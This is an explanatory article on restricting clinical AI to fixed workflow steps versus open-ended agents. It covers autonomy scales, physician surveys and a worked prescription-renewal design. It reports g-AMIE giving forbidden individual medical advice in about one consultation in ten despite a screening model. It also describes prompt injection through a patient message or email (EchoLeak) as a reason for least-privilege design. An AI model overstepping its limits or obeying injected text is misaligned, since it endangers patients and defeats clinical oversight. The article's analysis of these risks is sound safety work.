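# Limiting clinical AI to workflow automation: predictability, safety and regulation

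## What does it mean to limit a clinical AI system to workflow steps?

Clinical AI is software that uses trained statistical models to help with patient care or the paperwork it produces. Hospitals and clinics now use a lot of it, mostly for steps that people defined in advance, such as drafting visit notes, summarizing charts and assembling requests to insurers. They seldom let the software decide what to do next for a patient. Supporters value this restriction because staff can predict what the software will do and where it may go wrong. Critics reply that it leaves useful abilities unused, which harms patients who struggle to see a doctor at all.

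### Models, tools and agents

Most of the current dispute concerns systems built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and, by itself, only produces text. It generates one word-piece at a time, usually with some random choice, so two runs on the same input can differ in wording and sometimes in substance. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) notes that without outside evidence and checks, an LLM can generate plausible but false statements.

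Developers extend an LLM by giving it tools. They give the model a text description of the available operations, such as searching a database or fetching lab results, and the form a request must take. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that when the model is to use a tool, its reply contains a structured request. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the operation and returns the result as new text. The model has no direct access to the database, so whoever writes that software controls which requests are carried out.

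In medicine, the most important tool for an AI model is access to the electronic health record (EHR), the database where a hospital or practice keeps each patient's history, test results, medications, notes and orders. Reading from the EHR lets the model use the patient's own information. Writing to it carries more risk, because a nurse may act on an incorrect order and the next doctor may rely on an incorrect note.

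Developers build an AI agent by putting a model and its tools in a loop. Xu divides each turn of the loop into five steps: the system takes in an observation, retrieves what it has stored about the task, proposes an action, checks the proposal against rules, and executes it. The result feeds into the next turn, and the loop runs until the task looks complete or a preset limit stops it. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents with an emphasis on imaging, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) add a complication specific to medicine, which is that the agent never observes the patient's condition directly. It must keep revising an estimate of what is wrong from images, earlier reports and tool outputs, all of them incomplete, and it uses that estimate to choose each next step.

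### Who chooses the steps, and who approves the action

Anthropic separates workflows, in which LLMs and tools follow code paths that programmers wrote beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Prior authorization, the approval that many US insurers require before paying for a treatment, shows the difference. In a workflow, a program fetches the diagnosis and recent notes, an LLM picks out the passages relevant to the insurer's criteria, another LLM call drafts the letter, a few lines of code check that no field is empty, and a staff member reads the result and sends it. The model performs only those two steps and cannot add others. An agent would instead get a goal ("obtain approval for this scan") and a set of tools. It might search ten years of records, find that the physiotherapy notes are missing, write to the physiotherapist, or conclude that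 a different scan would be easier to get approved.

Anthropic recommends workflows for predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks, and agents for problems whose steps nobody can list in advance, though agents cost more and their errors can compound. This advice comes from the practical experience of the company and its customers, none of it specific to medicine, and the guide includes no measurements. Predictability here means how well someone can say beforehand what a system will do on a given case, including how it will fail. It differs from accuracy, since a highly predictable workflow can still often be wrong.

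A clinical AI system's autonomy depends on whether it chooses its own steps and whether a qualified clinician must accept an output before it takes effect. These two dimensions vary independently, and all four combinations make sense, but people often use the word "autonomous" without distinguishing between them.

| | A qualified person must accept the output | The output takes effect without acceptance |
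|---|---|---|
| **People fix the steps** | Software assembles an insurance request and a staff member signs it off | An insulin pump doses by fixed rules |
| **The model chooses the steps** | An agent investigates a case and advises a doctor | An agent diagnoses and treats alone |

Limiting a clinical AI system to workflow steps means fixing in advance which steps it takes. Whether a person must approve its output is a separate question. An insulin pump acts on a patient's body without anyone approving each dose, but an engineer can write down what it will do for any given reading. Nobody can say in advance which parts of a patient's record an advising agent will open, even if it changes nothing until a doctor agrees. Hospitals usually fix the steps and require approval at the same time, which is one reason people confuse the two limits.

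Published frameworks classify these limits in slightly different ways. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, so a developer can run the same model at any level. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt that scale and add a second one for agency, which they define as what the system can perceive and affect. The agency scale runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access and drafts that a person can still edit, to final submissions and payments that are hard to undo.

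Their two dimensions, autonomy and agency, are close to the two in the table but don't match them exactly. The autonomy scale mostly tracks human involvement, but at its middle levels the system also takes over the planning. Agency concerns what the system can access and do, regardless of who picks the steps, so a rigid workflow that can submit a final claim has more agency than an open-ended agent that can only read.

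A system's reach still matters when deciding whether to restrict it, because reach limits how much damage the system can do. Safin and Balta argue that the less a person is able to step in and correct errors, the narrower the system's reach has to be. By that reasoning, an unsupervised agent that only reads and reports is workable today, while one that writes to official records faces the highest barriers. They offer this as a sketch, with examples from public administration, and assume no formal relationship between the two scales. Xu similarly advises that agents in general can run read-only queries with little checking, but that irreversible actions call for more verification or a person's confirmation.

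### Ladders of medical autonomy

Medicine has its own scales. The one with the most practical weight in the United States comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), the national physicians' association, which maintains the CPT codes that doctors use to report and bill their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026, sorts software into three categories:

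- Assistive software presents clinically relevant data. It derives no score or class and draws no conclusion, and a physician must interpret what it shows.
- Augmentative software produces something different in kind from its input, such as a risk score or an index, and leaves the interpretation to others.
- Autonomous software interprets by itself. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must accept or reject. At Level II it gives a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action. At Level III it starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

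This taxonomy classifies autonomous systems by the clinician approval they require, and systems in the lower categories by how far their output goes toward a conclusion. The choice of steps is deliberately not a criterion at any level. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* describes the scheme as based on output, regardless of the underlying technology.

The CPT scheme's levels of autonomy can look odd. An open-ended agent that searches a chart and ends with a recommendation would count as Level I, while an insulin pump whose every dose follows from a written rule fits the wording of Level III. Someone concerned with predictability would rank the two the other way round. Software that only drafts insurance requests seems to fall outside the scheme, because the output has to serve the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. This is not a defect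 in a billing scheme, which has to establish what work the physician still does, but it means a hospital can learn little from the word "autonomous" in a CPT code about how predictable the software is. The question comes up more often now that the scheme has grown from one classified code in 2021 to 43.

Zhu and colleagues propose a scale on which an AI agent first gains the choice of steps and then stops needing routine approval. At Level 1, the agent answers explicit requests and a clinician confirms everything. At Level 2, it chooses its own steps, breaking tasks down and calling tools on its own initiative, but a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At Level 3, it runs a whole workflow from image to report to follow-up and calls a person only for exceptions. They judge that no current system fully achieves Level 3. The insulin pump doesn't fit naturally on this scale,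 because it acts without approval but doesn't choose its own steps.

A single number for autonomy always loses some information because it combines features that can vary separately. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* lists agentic capability, decision authority and oversight in separate columns, but each level still fixes all three together. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in care, recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without input, and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. Separate reporting is probably more useful to a hospital deciding what to buy.

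### What developers and clinical staff mean by "agentic"

People who work with healthcare AI differ even more than scholars do in how they divide up autonomy. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a study run mainly from Stanford University, draws on interviews with 20 people in the United States who develop healthcare AI, fit it into hospitals or use it. The interviews took place by video between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand, and ended with 67 codes in six groups.

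Developers described an agent much as computer scientists do, as something that plans, splits a problem into parts, remembers, retrieves information and uses tools. According to the researchers, clinical users and implementers meant something far narrower. One participant, a PhD student in biomedical data science rather than a clinician, described the healthcare meaning as "automating a workflow with concrete steps". In this view, people deliberately limit or rule out agency so that the system stays predictable and safe and fits the way clinicians already work. A start-up founder preferred to speak of a spectrum, from passive listening to conversation. An ethics and policy fellow would not call most current products agentic, because each does only one task. A professor of medicine called the term a buzzword that the field keeps reapplying to whatever last year's systems could not do.

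Because of this disagreement, a vendor and a hospital can sign a contract for an "agentic" product and mean different things by the word. When something goes wrong, each can claim that someone else is responsible.

Participants gave several reasons for keeping the systems restricted. The founder warned that software writing patient histories straight into the permanent record unchecked would, over enough patients, make terrible mistakes, even though documentation seems low-risk. He also reported that clinicians want determinism, meaning the same answer every time, and he saw the systems' occasional errors as a limit he did not know how to overcome. The professor of medicine described asking a multi-agent system which clinical trials one patient was eligible for and sometimes getting four, sometimes none. Liability was another reason, because a surgeon who doubts a tool is still "on the hook"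 for the result.

Weak evaluation underlay all of these. The professor said the field does not yet know which metrics matter. A physician-researcher said that nobody has done the serious testing a system without human oversight would need, and that having several agents work together would make such testing even harder. An imaging researcher complained that public test sets leave out unusual cases, so a system trained on them fails in a real practice. The founder's company relied on a small group of dedicated physicians to try each change first, which is sensible, but the company can expand this testing only as fast as it can find willing physicians.

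Participants said agents had worked for prior authorization, billing, scheduling and taking notes by listening to the visit. They said the same of decision support with explicit approval, such as an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators (implants that treat movement disorders with electrical pulses). It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings. Participants considered autonomous diagnosis, complex multi-step reasoning and real-time intervention in emergencies beyond what agents could do. Capability was not always the obstacle. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors, administrators and a series of forms, so an agent that fills in the forms does only part of the job.

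One of the PhD students said that start-ups cluster around prior authorization and billing because these generally do not affect patient safety. That is truer for the clinic requesting authorization than for the insurer deciding on it, since a refusal can delay treatment. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* cites a 2025 AMA survey in which 61 percent of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI in these decisions.

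The study is good evidence that the word "agentic" has no settled meaning and of the reasons people give for caution. The researchers chose participants deliberately and then found more through referrals, which suits a search for the range of views but cannot show how common any view is. Most participants worked in academic medical centers, technology companies or research institutions. The study labels only two of the 20, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, as a "clinical end user". The sample included few or no patients, hospital administrators, regulators or people from rural or community hospitals. The researchers acknowledge these gaps and add that they relied on what participants told them and did not observe the systems in use.

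Two of their conclusions go beyond what the interviews can support. They write that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. That may be true of the LLM systems participants seem to have had in mind, but it overlooks older devices such as the insulin pump. They also write that autonomy is "decreasing" in deployment, but a single round of interviews cannot establish a trend.

### What is in use in 2026

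The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), named for the AMA's preferred term for AI, is the best recent source of figures on physicians' AI use. It surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2. Its adoption rate has been reported as both 72 percent and 81 percent. The questionnaire listed 17 uses of AI and asked which ones physicians currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 percent chose at least one, 9 percent were uncertain which uses their practice offers, and 19 percent reported none. The 81 percent figure combines the first two groups, and the detailed findings correctly label it "any awareness or use". However, the executive summary says more than 80 percent "currently use AI", and the AMA's press release (2026) says 81 percent use AI in their practices, more than double the 38 percent in 2023.

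The figure for use is therefore 72 percent, up from 48 percent in 2024 and nearly double the 38 percent in 2023. The comparison is somewhat loose because the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to count partly completed questionnaires. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against what hospitals had installed.

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
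| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Nearly every use in the table produces text that a physician reads before anyone acts on it, and the one diagnostic use is labeled assistive. Physicians also expected the use of AI for insurance requests to spread. Among those who thought automated pre-authorization was relevant to their work, 43 percent already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. These findings agree with the interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, and with a governance framework published in 2026. *Separating Capability from Permission* sets out five levels of permitted autonomy and predicts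 that most real applications will stay within the lower three.

But the AMA counted tasks, and the same task can be done in fixed steps or in steps the AI chooses. A physician who asks for a summary of the research on a drug would tick the same box whether the tool made a single LLM call or ran an agent that chose its own twenty searches. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the 72 percent is workflow-limited in the strict sense, though it suggests that approval remains the norm.

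### How far to go

Opinion on what should come next falls into three camps, and the AMA has supplied texts for two of them.

The restrictive position confines AI to supporting roles under physician oversight. TechTarget reports that in 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to oppose using autonomous or even semiautonomous AI in place of physician review in coverage decisions.

The staged position would let software take on clinical functions one at a time as results accumulate. A nonbinding AMA framework from October 2026 describes the principle as authority "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (quoted in Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

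The medical journal *JAMA* published a case for autonomous care in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, University of Pennsylvania researchers, Curai Health head Neal Khosla and venture investor Vinod Khosla argued that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians in the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI.

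## How is a workflow-limited clinical system built?

A hypothetical refill request shows how the parts of a workflow-limited system fit together. A 61-year-old woman has taken 20 mg of lisinopril once a day for three years. She is about to run out, so she asks for another year's supply through her clinic's website. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. ACE inhibitors can impair the kidneys and raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat, so patients who take them need regular blood tests.

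The clinic wants software to do the checking and prepare the order, but not to decide how to treat the patient's blood pressure.

### A fixed sequence with the model inside it

Developers first write the order of the steps in ordinary code. At any moment the request is in one of a short list of states, such as "identity confirmed" or "waiting for clinician", and the code specifies which states can follow each one. This structure, called a finite-state machine, prevents skipped and invented steps. If the only path to the pharmacy order runs through the potassium check, no output from the model can bypass that check.

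*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) proposes a general design for LLM workflows to address the problem that a minor error in one step of a model's reasoning can grow in later steps. In this design, code determines when and where the model runs, but not how the model reaches its answer.

*Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes deterministic steps, such as comparing two dates, from steps that need a model's judgment, where software must validate the model's output before it takes effect. It also includes approval steps, where a person or a policy approves, rejects or defers. In the renewal, nearly every step is deterministic. The model only reads free text (the patient's message and any recent hospital letter) and extracts the drug, dose, frequency, any new symptoms and any other medicines.

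The developers also require the model's answer to follow a set format, called a schema. The drug must be a name from the clinic's list, the dose must be a number with a unit, and the symptom field must contain "yes" or "no" with the patient's own words attached. Code rejects anything else, so a phrase like "same as usual" can't end up in the dose field and cause an error in a later step.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an insurance request for a GLP-1 drug, a type used for diabetes and weight loss. An LLM writes the program once, in advance, and the program must pass a series of tests before use. When a request arrives, a model reads the chart summary and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, the latest A1c (a measure of average blood sugar), the body mass index (BMI), and whether the treatments that the insurer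 wants tried first have failed. The code allows the model three attempts. If the A1c is outside the range 3 to 20, the code sends the case to a person. Otherwise, it applies the coverage rule without using the model and logs the decision.

The finished programs were tested on 400 software tasks that needed no model calls once the program was written, and they gave identical results on every repeat. When the same LLM was called afresh each time instead, the results were identical in 95 percent of cases. The consistency comes from the code, so the output of any step that still calls a model can vary. The tests involved no patients, and several of the researchers work for a company, XY.AI Labs.

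### From identity check to pharmacy order

The clinic's system might take the lisinopril request through nine steps.

| Step | Done by | Rule | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Code | Name, birth date and record number match exactly one patient | Match: continue. Otherwise: staff member |
| 2. Reading | Model | Extract drug, dose, frequency, symptoms and other medicines in the set format | Valid: continue. Invalid after three tries: staff member. Symptom or new medicine: nurse |
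| 3. Prescription | Code | Drug and dose match an active prescription and fall within the clinic's dose range | Match: continue. Otherwise: clinician |
| 4. Contraindications | Code | No recorded allergy, positive pregnancy test or interacting drug | None: continue. Any: clinician |
| 5. Monitoring | Code | Blood pressure, potassium and creatinine (a kidney measure) are recent and within limits | In range: continue. Overdue: short supply and a test. Out of range: clinician, same day |
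| 6. Last visit | Code | Visit within 12 months | Yes: full supply. No: up to three months and an appointment |
| 7. Draft | Code | Copy drug and dose from the active prescription into a template | Draft order |
| 8. Approval | Clinician | Review the draft, the results and the patient's message | Approve, reject or defer |
| 9. Pharmacy | Code | Draft unchanged since approval, and no earlier order for this request | Send once. Otherwise: stop and alert staff |

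The example is invented, but most of its rules have real counterparts. A standing order for refills from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) requires a visit within the past 12 months but allows overdue patients up to three months of medicine, which gives them time for a visit. Without this middle option, a system could only approve or refuse refills, and it would cut off a patient's treatment over a missed appointment.

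Dose rules can also have an outcome between approval and refusal. An Ontario primary-care directive available from AFHTO, an association of family health teams, caps metoprolol, another blood-pressure drug, at 100 mg twice daily, or 200 mg twice daily in consultation with a physician. Software following this rule would approve doses up to the first limit, refer doses between the two limits to a physician, and block anything higher.

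The developers must also decide how to combine the separate checks. *Point of Care CKD Optimization Clinic (PROTECT KIDNEY) Traffic Light Protocol* (Gama, 2025), a King's College London procedure for kidney patients, grades blood pressure, creatinine and potassium as green, amber or red. The outcome is green only if all three are green, and a single red makes the outcome red. A good blood pressure reading therefore can't offset a dangerous potassium level, which could happen if the program added the results into one score.

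A hard rule depends on the number in it, and the published numbers differ. For a patient on a stable dose of an ACE inhibitor, the Ontario directive calls for blood tests every 6 to 12 months. *ACE inhibitors and ARBs*, a clinical review of these drugs and a related class, gives an interval of four months. A patient last tested eight months ago is therefore overdue under the review but not under the directive. The software will apply the chosen interval consistently, but someone at the clinic has to choose it and defend it.

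### How much goes to a person

Each rule also sets an escalation threshold, the point at which a case leaves the automatic path. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) provides rare figures from practice. In 2022, Mayo Clinic added a rule check to renewal requests for blood-pressure medicines at two of its primary-care practices. The check used no LLM, only structured data, meaning values stored in labeled fields of the record. It covered blood pressure readings from the past 24 months, laboratory results from the past 12, visit dates and, for patients of childbearing age, any positive pregnancy test.

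Of 19,968 requests, 46 percent passed Mayo's check, so a system that sent every failure to a person would have sent more than half of the requests. The check only showed a green or red mark under the request and left the decision to the clinician. When some physicians asked whether a red mark made them responsible for the missing item, the project team replied that it was only for their information. Clinicians approved 90 percent of all requests, so they approved at least 81 percent of the flagged ones. Blood pressure control didn't improve compared with similar Mayo practices that lacked the tool, though all the practices were running other programs for high blood pressure at the time. The researchers also suspect that clinicians with overloaded inboxes paid little attention to renewals.

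In a workflow-limited system, a failed check reroutes the request. This makes the rule harder to ignore, but an overly strict rule creates a queue of rerouted requests. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest grading the urgency, with immediate notice for critical values and scheduled review for borderline ones. Their hypothetical example is a monitor for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. They warn against both sending more alerts than anyone can read and setting thresholds so loose that an emergency gets through.

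Clinician approval comes just before the step that is hard to undo. The clinic can easily correct a draft prescription, but once the pharmacy has dispensed the tablets, the patient may take them. Clinicians may still miss errors when they review the draft. Removing their approval, as a renewal service in Utah set out to do for some medicines, raises separate questions.

### Permissions, logs and versions

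The remaining parts limit what the system can access or change and help people find out what it did. The clinic's program can take only a few actions: read certain fields, create a draft, place a request in a staff queue, send a message from a template, book a test or an appointment, and transmit an approved order. It has no action for changing a dose or stopping a drug, so if the model's output recommends halving the dose, no code can carry that out.

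Access to records is equally narrow. The program can read this patient's medication list, a few test results, her blood pressure readings and her visit dates, and the model receives only the message and the letter. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends such "least-privilege" permissions partly because text from outside can contain instructions that a model follows, an attack known as prompt injection. It cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A patient's message could also contain hidden instructions. In the renewal workflow, these could still corrupt the extracted fields, but they couldn't make the model open another patient's chart, because it has no tool for doing so.

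The log records the input, the extracted fields, the result of each rule, the name of the approver and the time. Without it, a clinic that discovered a patient had received the wrong dose could not tell whether the error came from the model, a rule or a person. Qi and colleagues add that logs should show any tampering and should leave out personal details where possible, since a complete log is a second copy of the patient's private information.

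Developers also fix the model version. A supplier can replace a model with a newer one that is better on average but interprets certain phrases differently, which would change the clinic's results even if its rules stayed the same. Trooskens and colleagues warn that a model update may require new validation. Dinc and Ardic object to systems that keep adapting unsupervised, because their results become harder to reproduce and responsibility becomes harder to assign. The clinic could keep a few hundred old requests with known correct answers and test each new version on them before switching.

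### Two harder cases

Suppose the patient had a blood test nine days ago and her potassium was 5.9 mmol/L, above the clinic's limit of 5.5. At step 5, the code compares the two numbers, stops the renewal and alerts a clinician the same day. The model has no influence on this step, so the potassium rule would still work even if the model misread her entire message.

The rule has to test the result's value as well as its date, because the patient would pass a check for a recent test alone. The result also has to be in the right field. If an outside laboratory faxed the report and someone scanned it into the chart as an image, the code would find last autumn's normal value instead and let the request continue.

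When the rule stops a renewal, it hands the case to a clinician rather than refusing the renewal. *ACE inhibitors and ARBs* advises clinicians to respond to rising potassium by first addressing contributing factors, such as another drug, and then adjusting the dose if that doesn't help. Deciding this takes judgment that the designers deliberately left out of the software.

Suppose instead her potassium is normal and her message reads, "Same as last time, please. I've been getting dizzy when I stand up." Dizziness on standing can mean her blood pressure has become too low. bpacnz, a New Zealand organization that advises prescribers, lists low blood pressure among the cautions for ACE inhibitors. But her last recorded reading, from four months ago, was fine, and her identity, prescription, tests and last visit all pass.

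Only the model can catch this, at step 2. If it fills in "yes" for a new symptom, a nurse sees the request. If it fills in "no", the request moves on because the answer has the right format. The same problem arises if she mentions that she has been taking ibuprofen for her knee. bpacnz warns that combining an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and a painkiller of ibuprofen's type can injure the kidneys. A rule can check for that combination only among the drugs on her medication list, which may not include ibuprofen because people can buy it without a prescription.

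The clinic can reduce its dependence on the model. The request form could use tick boxes to ask about dizziness and other medicines, so that a rule can process the answers, though this relies on patients answering carefully. The clinic could also send every message that contains more than a bare request to a nurse, but this would lengthen the queue. At the least, the approval screen should show the patient's original message beside the draft, so that the clinician can still see the symptom if the model misreads the message at step 2.

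### The same request in the hands of an open-ended agent

The clinic could instead tell an open-ended agent to "handle this renewal request safely". *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment for medical agents, gives a good idea of the tools such an agent would have. Agents in that environment can search a patient's problems, test results, social history, medication orders, procedures and clinical notes. They can also create medication orders, test and referral requests, appointments and messages to patients.

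With these tools, an agent could handle the dizziness far better than the fixed workflow. It might connect the symptom with a cardiologist's note from last year, ask the patient for a home blood pressure reading, and recommend a lower dose. It might also find the faxed potassium result, if the scanned text is searchable. *MedSWFlow* (2026), a fixed workflow for drafting social-work care plans, acknowledges that its own fixed sequence can't fully capture a process that keeps changing.

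But the agent might also never check the potassium. In *MedAgentBench* (2025), another test environment, one kind of task instructs an agent to check a patient's latest potassium and order a replacement dose if it is too low. Even with that instruction, the agent plans its own calls to the record system and sends the orders itself. The fixed workflow checks potassium on every request because the code runs the check, whereas the agent checks it only if the model decides to, and errors can build up as the number of such decisions grows. *PhysicianBench* records every tool call, so a reviewer can see afterwards what an agent did. But if someone asked a clinic manager before the run whether the agent always checks potassium, the manager could answer only with a percentage from past tests.

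### Agents inside fixed limits

Some designs try to keep part of the agent's flexibility within a fixed structure. In one design described in Xu's survey of agent systems, a planner proposes a plan with explicit constraints, and a separate executor carries it out under stricter permissions. Because the planner can't carry out its own plans, it can be given more freedom in what it proposes.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) built and tested a more elaborate design, g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text in three fixed phases. It first takes a history, then asks targeted questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and finally summarizes the patient's answers for the patient to confirm. Within each phase it chooses its own questions, up to a maximum number of turns. It must not give the patient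 individual medical advice, so a second model screens every reply and has up to three attempts to revise it. The system then writes a note in a format that the software enforces and a draft message with the diagnosis and plan. A physician reviews and edits both, and either authorizes the message or arranges a follow-up.

In 60 simulated cases played by actors, g-AMIE avoided individual advice in 90.0 percent of consultations. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restriction did so in 91.7 percent, and primary care physicians in 71.7 percent. The system's questions covered 64.2 percent of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either human group's did.

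g-AMIE broke its central restriction, the ban on giving medical advice, in one consultation out of ten, even though a second model checked for violations. Ordinary code can't recognize medical advice in a sentence, so a model has to enforce that rule. Code can enforce the physician's sign-off, however, by withholding the final message until someone authorizes it. A buyer should ask whether code or a model enforces each limit in such a product, because the two kinds of enforcement fail at very different rates.

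The Clinical Harness, proposed in 2026, would put a separate layer of control between an agent and patient care. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, start from units that they call clinical AI skills. A skill is a defined task, such as estimating bone density from a CT scan, with a card that lists its intended patients, inputs, outputs, exclusions, supporting evidence, fallback and required human review. The harness has four layers:

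- Guardrails check that inputs are complete and plausible, enforce hard clinical limits, and require a clinician's confirmation for high-risk decisions.
- A registry stores the cards and blocks any skill that is unregistered or used outside its stated purpose.
- An orchestration layer moves the case through a fixed graph of states and records why it took each branch.
- An audit layer logs versions, outputs, clinicians' actions and outcomes, and can trigger a restriction or suspension if, for example, clinicians keep overriding a skill.

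An agent may sit on top of this and propose the next step. The harness determines whether the step is permitted, what evidence it needs and when a clinician must intervene. In the renewal example, the agent might propose a blood pressure check because of the dizziness, and the harness would allow it if a registered skill covers the check and the current state permits it. If the agent proposed halving the dose, the harness would refer the question to a clinician. The researchers' example of a treatment-planning skill, for osteoporosis, similarly excludes prescribing, placing orders and adjusting doses.

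Single-task checks miss cases where two skills are each valid but unsafe together because they assume different patients, units or time windows. Xu and colleagues therefore call for separate validation of each combination, and a new version number whenever a model, prompt, knowledge base or rule changes. When two skills disagree, the harness sends the conflict for reconciliation or review instead of averaging the results.

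The Clinical Harness is only a proposal. The paper contains no data or code, and it describes its nine osteoporosis skills as an "architectural specification". The researchers recommend testing each skill first, then running the whole harness on real cases without affecting care, to see which checks are triggered and how often it disagrees with clinicians. Only then would clinicians use it in a prospective study. The researchers also say that the harness can't make an unvalidated model safe.

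It is unclear how much an agent would add under such control. If the graph allows only one or two next steps from each state, the agent has little to choose and the result is close to an ordinary workflow. Allowing many steps makes the agent more useful but its path harder to predict. A trial would have to measure both effects while varying the number of permitted steps, and nobody has published one for this design.

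### A wrong extraction passes every later rule

None of these structures can detect whether the model read the text correctly. Suppose a hospital treated the patient last month and wrote in its letter "lisinopril reduced from 20 mg to 10 mg", but nobody updated the clinic's medication list. The model extracts 20 mg, which is a number with a unit, lies within the dose range, and matches the active prescription. The blood tests are normal, so the code drafts an order for twice the dose she should be taking.

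The range check would have stopped the request if the model had extracted 200 mg, but it misses plausible errors, which are the dangerous ones here. The developers could require the model to quote the words it relied on and have code confirm that the quotation appears in the letter. This catches invented facts, but the request would still pass because "20 mg" does appear in the letter.

In some designs, later steps explicitly depend on the output of the first. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), the first step turns the case text into a fixed set of fields, which every later step uses as its only source of facts about the patient. This is meant to stop later steps from introducing made-up facts, but it also keeps them from going back to the original text, which might have exposed a mistake.

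The insurance example from Trooskens and colleagues has a similar weak point. Its rule approves the drug as soon as the diabetes field is "yes", and no range check can test a yes-or-no answer. A wrong "yes" leads straight to approval and a wrong "no" can lead to a denial, and the log shows no error in either case. The A1c check also runs only if the model supplied a value, so a missing value is not caught. The translation from rule to code needs checking too, because the written specification requires a BMI between 10 and 100, but the program printed with it tests only the A1c.

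The researchers acknowledge that checking the format "cannot detect semantic hallucination", meaning a well-formed answer with false content. In their other experiment, on 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned, a program with fixed steps and confined model calls got 80.0 percent of key fields exactly right, the same as the model asked directly without that structure. The structured program did better on individual invoice lines, at 80.4 against 74.5 percent. Simple pattern matching without a model got only 20.3 percent of key fields right. These rates don't carry over to clinical notes, but they give no reason to expect that fixing the steps makes a model read key facts more accurately.

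The best protection is to avoid extraction where possible, taking the dose from a structured field and sending any hospital letter that mentions the drug to a person. Where the clinic still needs the model for extraction, it has to measure the error rate itself, because published research offers little guidance. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels. A plausible misreading raises no alert, so reviewing only the escalated cases would miss it, and staff would need to reread a random sample of the requests that passed every check.

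## Why is an open-ended clinical agent harder to predict?

An open-ended agent is harder to predict than a workflow-limited system because it leaves more decisions to a model, which may decide the same case differently the next time. Developers usually publish average accuracy, which doesn't measure this inconsistency. A clinic manager who knows that an agent handles 90 percent of renewal requests correctly still can't tell which requests it will get wrong, or whether it would get the same ones wrong tomorrow.

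### What accuracy leaves out

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power judge a system by more than its average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents and measures several properties separately from accuracy.

The clinic could test consistency by submitting the same lisinopril request five times and checking whether all five runs end the same way. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* calls such agreement "repeatability" and reserves "reproducibility" for agreement under planned changes, such as a different user.

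A system is robust to rewording if "pls refill my bp pills, same as b4" leads to the same order as a carefully written request with the same content. A system that always responds the same way to the same wording can still treat two patients differently if they word the same request in different ways.

An agent also needs to stop and hand over a case when the case needs a person. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by asking the agent, after each task, how confident it is from 0 to 100. They then check calibration (whether the agent is right on about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80) and discrimination (whether wrong answers get lower ratings than right ones). An agent that reports 90 percent confidence every time, and is right 90 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but the clinic can't use its ratings to pick out the cases that need a person. The researchers call the property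 these checks measure "predictability", which is narrower than the ordinary sense of knowing beforehand what a system will do.

### Why the same request can get different answers

An LLM calculates a probability for every word-piece that could come next, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. If the model gives "renew" a probability of 60 percent and "refer" 40 percent, the software picks "refer" 40 percent of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "refer" drops to about 31 percent. At zero, it always picks "renew".

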